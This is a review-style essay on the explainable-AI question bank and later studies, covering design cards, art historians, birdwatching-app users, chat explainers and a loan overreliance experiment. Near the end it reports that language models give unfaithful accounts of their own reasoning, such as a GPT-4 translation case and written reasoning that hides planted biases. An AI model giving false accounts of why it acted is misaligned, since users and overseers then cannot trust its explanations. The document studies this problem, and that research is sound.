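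*Explainable AI Design Cards* (Bryan-Kinns, 2026) lists the 2020 question bank paper as one of three sources for its card kit, along with a manifesto about explainable AI in the arts. Users of the kit first discuss what they need AI for and then what they need explained. For each need, they choose an explanation strategy, such as explaining the whole model or a single outcome, and then an interface solution, such as a heatmap or a list of important features. The solution cards give advantages and drawbacks. For instance, example-based explanations are good for individual outcomes but don't explain why.

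One card in the *Explainable AI (XAI) Design Cards* nearly repeats the opening question of the 2021 process, which is what the AI must answer to be "trustworthy and effective for you", and why. The more specific prompts cover how the AI works and how engineers trained it, why it made a particular decision, how well it performs and what data it uses. None of them covers *Why not*, *What if*, *How to be that* or *How to still be this*. Contrastive explanations appear only later, among the interface solutions, with the warning that they depend on reasonable examples. A team using the cards at the hospital would have heard the question that six of the nine clinicians asked only if the clinicians raised it themselves. The kit's four steps also end when the team chooses an interface, so they don't include the kind of check that exposed the hospital team's mistake.

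## Does the bank cover what users ask, and do the answers help them?

Researchers tested the bank with people who were using an AI system and found it useful but incomplete. It lacked questions about how to operate the system, what range of results it can return and who is behind it. It is less clear whether the answers help people. In an experiment with 306 participants, those who could look up answers to questions from six of the bank's categories were more likely than those without explanations to abandon a correct decision when the AI disagreed.

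### Twelve art historians and 11 new questions

Sipos and colleagues collected questions directly from users at work, whereas the 2020 interviews had gathered them through designers. In March and April 2022, they asked 12 art historians to think aloud while looking for pictures for their own research. The historians used imgs.ai, which searches museum collections for visually similar images, in sessions of about 25 minutes. The researchers didn't encourage them to talk about explanations, so the questions arose from the task.

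Three researchers then separately compared the transcripts with the bank's 49 questions (Liao and colleagues count 50 in their 2021 version). They discussed every label until they agreed. Remarks that matched no question became candidates for new ones, and the researchers dropped any that made sense only for this tool.

Eleven new questions remained. Four were about output: where a recommended picture came from, what range of pictures the system could return, how many it could return, and why it had shown some before the user had searched for anything. Two were about the effect of settings the user could change, and two were about the interface. The last three were about how updates had affected the system, whether it learned from this particular user, and who was responsible for it.

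Several of these gaps arise because the bank's questions are written for a system that predicts P or Q for a single case, whereas a search tool returns many pictures and lets the user adjust how it searches. The study is small and covers one profession. Sipos and colleagues don't report what share of the remarks fitted the existing questions, so there is no figure to compare with the 73% from the IBM interviews.

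The researchers also had trouble telling some of the bank's questions apart. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?". Both are in the *How* category, so a team that only wants to rank categories can ignore the difference. Vague terms cause more trouble, such as "parameters", which could mean values the developers set or settings the user can change. Sipos and colleagues wrote definitions for all the questions, old and new, but have not yet tested whether other people find them clear.

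### Do questions about buttons count?

The two interface questions are about what the system lets a user do, such as upload a picture, and what a particular button or menu does. Sipos and colleagues put them in a new category, and disagree with Liao and colleagues about whether such questions belong in the bank. They say Liao's team saw published usability guidelines for AI as relevant to explanation, but left usability needs out because the guidelines didn't show how to act on them. Sipos and colleagues argue that users still have these needs even if nobody knows how to meet them.

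*Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025) adds support, citing a survey of 84 software users whose explanation needs included user interfaces, privacy and security. But a designer can explain most buttons without knowing anything about the model. A team that counts questions about the interface with the rest might label its buttons and believe it had explained its AI.

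Questions about the interface and questions about the model overlap. Users of imgs.ai choose an "embedding" from a menu. An embedding is the compressed description of an image that the system uses to judge which pictures are alike. Someone who asks what the menu does is asking about the interface, but the answer has to touch on how the model compares pictures.

The dispute is partly about what human-centered XAI should include. Sipos and colleagues' examples of the field include the question bank and a later paper by Liao and Kush Varshney, *Human-Centered Explainable AI: From Algorithms to User Experiences* (2022). If the field starts from what users need to understand, there is little reason to exclude a question just because its answer isn't about the algorithm.

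### Birdwatchers who were curious about everything

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) used the bank to interview 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They turned the bank's nine categories into a survey and added a tenth, *Transparency*, about the experts and social setting around a system. Participants marked the questions they could already answer and those they were curious about. For every question, most or all participants marked that they knew the answer, were curious about it, or both.

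When the interviewers asked people how much trouble they would take to find the answers, half said they wouldn't go far out of their way. One said they would never have thought of the questions about particular predictions on their own. A team with only the survey might have concluded that Merlin should explain everything, because, as Obaidi and colleagues warned, people tend to say yes when someone offers them an explanation.

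All 20 users wanted information that would help them get better results from the app. They asked what it could and could not do, and which moment in a recording had led it to name a species. Eight wanted to see how confident it was, and one of them insisted on percentages. IBM's designers had doubted that such scores were useful. They may have misjudged users, or the scores may be more useful to birdwatchers choosing between similar species.

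Some participants had been running their own *What if* experiments, shortening a recording or removing the location to see whether the answer changed. This is better evidence of demand than the three counterfactual questions from the IBM interviews, because these users made the effort unprompted.

Kim and colleagues also showed participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for Merlin's identifications. Fourteen participants named a favourite that matched parts of their photograph to parts of known pictures of the species. Many found heatmaps, which highlight the important regions of the photograph, too coarse. One asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" All four kinds answer *Why*, so a designer who knew only the question category could have chosen any of them.

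### Chat systems built on the bank

A chat system can let people ask in their own words if it can work out which question they mean. In *XAgent*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) describe a system that uses the bank to do this, improving on a 2022 prototype. They generated paraphrases of the bank's questions and trained a classifier to match whatever a user types to one of the originals. The system then runs the explanation method assigned to that question, puts the result into a template, and has the language model Llama 2 improve the wording.

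The prototype did not answer when it found no good match. XAgent instead offers the five closest questions, so someone with a question outside the bank may have to choose a similar one. Nguyen and colleagues report no user study.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a system that compares the user's question with what the explanation on screen can show, and tells the user if the explanation can't support the conclusion they want to draw.

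Designers who study chat logs to learn what people want to know should account for the questions suggested on screen. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) reports that users in a test of a planning tool picked 61.7% of their 1,679 questions from suggestions.

### The loan experiment

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether a conversation helps people more than a dashboard. They recruited 306 people online to judge ten loan applications, each with 11 facts about the applicant. Participants first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's recommendation, with or without explanations, and could change their minds. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right in seven and wrong in three.

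Five methods covered six of the bank's categories:

| Method | What it showed | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence plot | How one feature affects predictions in general | How |
| SHAP | How much each feature counted in this case | Why |
| MACE | The smallest change that would reverse the prediction | Why, Why not, How to be that |
| What-If tool | The prediction for an altered applicant | What if, How to be that, How to still be this |
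| Decision tree | The steps leading to the prediction | Why, How to still be this |

One group got no explanations, and another chose among the five methods on a dashboard. Two groups used a chat where they clicked buttons to ask scripted questions. For one of these groups, the chat also referred to the three features the participant had relied on in the first decision. The last group could type anything to a chat agent that ran on the language model GPT-4 and used the same five methods.

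The researchers checked whether people relied on the AI sensibly by looking at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The participant should have switched if the AI was right and kept their own answer if it was wrong.

| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
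| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat using own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

All four groups that received explanations kept their own correct answers significantly less often than the group that received none. The drop from 57% to 29% with the dashboard is about 0.6 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. The further drop to 11% with the language-model chat is about 0.5 standard deviations. These scores are rough because each person saw only three wrong recommendations.

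People who used the scripted chat accepted correct advice more often than people who got no explanations, but the difference (p = 0.026) was not significant at the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had adopted because they were testing several hypotheses. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%, more than any group's average.

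According to the abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. The scripted chats averaged only slightly higher on some measures and took much longer. On the one objective measure of understanding, the language-model group scored significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. The researchers compared the features people said had influenced them with the features that most influenced the model, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would score badly.

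He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. Participants who found the explanations more useful did tend to keep fewer of their correct answers (a correlation of −0.30), but the team did not measure the illusion directly. The language-model group, which they added after registering their study plan, overrelied significantly more than the dashboard group but not significantly more than the groups with scripted chats.

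The experiment is good evidence that people can have a suitable explanation method for each of six kinds of question and still make poor use of an AI's advice. It is weaker evidence against the question-driven design process, because He and colleagues picked the categories themselves without asking participants what they wanted to know or why. They also left out *Performance*, which Liao and colleagues had connected with judging how far to rely on a system. People who knew the AI was wrong in three cases out of ten might have kept more of their own answers. No group got badly matched explanations, so the results don't show whether matching explanations to questions is better than giving everyone the same feature ranking.

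### Language models and agents

Liao and colleagues wrote the question bank with prediction systems in mind. A language model can take almost any text and write something new in reply, and an agent built on one carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. People ask many of the same kinds of questions about language models and agents, but the techniques in the 2021 mapping guide often can't answer those questions well.

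In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022), Sun, Agarwal and colleagues showed 43 software engineers, data scientists and other technical staff real output from models that write code, and asked what they would want to know. The participants' questions fell into 11 categories, seven of which correspond to categories in the bank. The other four, which had not been prominent in the bank, were *Input*, *Control*, *Limitations*, and *System requirements and impact*.

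*Input* here means what the user gives the model, whereas the question bank used the word for training data. Input was the most common category, at about 16% of questions. One group asked whether they could describe a whole problem in one well-written sentence or had to break it into pieces. A loan applicant doesn't have that choice, because the lender's form determines what the model receives.

*Why* and *Why not* together ranked only seventh, although questions about particular predictions had often ranked first at IBM. The difference may be due to the type of system, or to when the engineers were asked. Most of them had no experience with such tools, and the IBM designers had said that new users ask about data and output. People who had used a code-writing model for months might ask *Why* more often.

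Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, explain why older techniques are a poor fit for language models. Their points apply to several of the bank's categories:

| Category | A question that carries over | The difficulty in answering it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What did the model learn from? | The data are vast, and companies often keep the details secret |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | It depends on the task and wording, and a product may perform differently from the model it uses |
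| Why | Why did it give this answer? | Methods that show which words mattered can mislead |
| What if | What if I reword my request? | The user can try it, but even the same wording can produce different answers |

Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, but the reason it gives may not be the real one. Liao and Vaughan reprint an example from an early version of GPT-4. The model translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with the masculine noun and, when asked why, said the masculine was the usual default. It then listed teaching among the professions whose default is feminine. But in a new session it translated "The teacher is here" with the masculine noun and again gave the masculine default as its reason.

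Models that write out their reasoning before answering can have the same fault. Liao and Vaughan cite a study in which researchers planted biases in the prompts, which strongly influenced the models' answers but weren't mentioned in the written reasoning. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) still counts unfaithful reasoning among the problems of explaining language models. Faithful content may not be enough to prevent overreliance, either. In the loan experiment, the language-model chat based its explanations on the results of the five methods, and its users still overrelied.

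Some new questions are simple to answer if a company is willing. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) examined people's views on seeing a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions its operator gives it. One reason for wanting to see it was to find out whether the chatbot favours speed, depth or accuracy. That is close to a *How* question, and the operator could answer it by publishing the prompt. Some people would rather not see it, because it might spoil the illusion of a natural conversation.

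Questions about agents are harder to fit into the bank. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, expect users to ask why they got a result, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. The first is the bank's *Why*, and the third overlaps with *Output*, which includes what to do with a result. But the bank has no good place for the second, which concerns a series of steps rather than the whole model or a single prediction. Suppose an agent books the wrong hotel because it read an outdated web page several steps earlier. A feature ranking might show which words led to the final booking, but the user needs to know that the agent relied on an outdated page.

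Raza and colleagues argue that existing methods mostly explain isolated steps like that final booking. They propose keeping a record of each task that includes a summary of the agent's plan and what it sent to and received from its tools. They ran no user studies, so their three questions are still experts' ideas of what people will ask. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) instead collects users' own questions for robots, partly to show developers what a robot should record. Collecting questions first matters more for robots and agents than for a loan model, because an engineer can usually run SHAP on an old loan decision but may be unable to reconstruct a step that an agent never logged.

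A full record would not suit everyone. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), people who build systems of cooperating agents said developers need to see exactly what an agent is working on. Several thought it was more important to make clear to users without a technical background what the system can and cannot do. Merlin's users had also asked for this.
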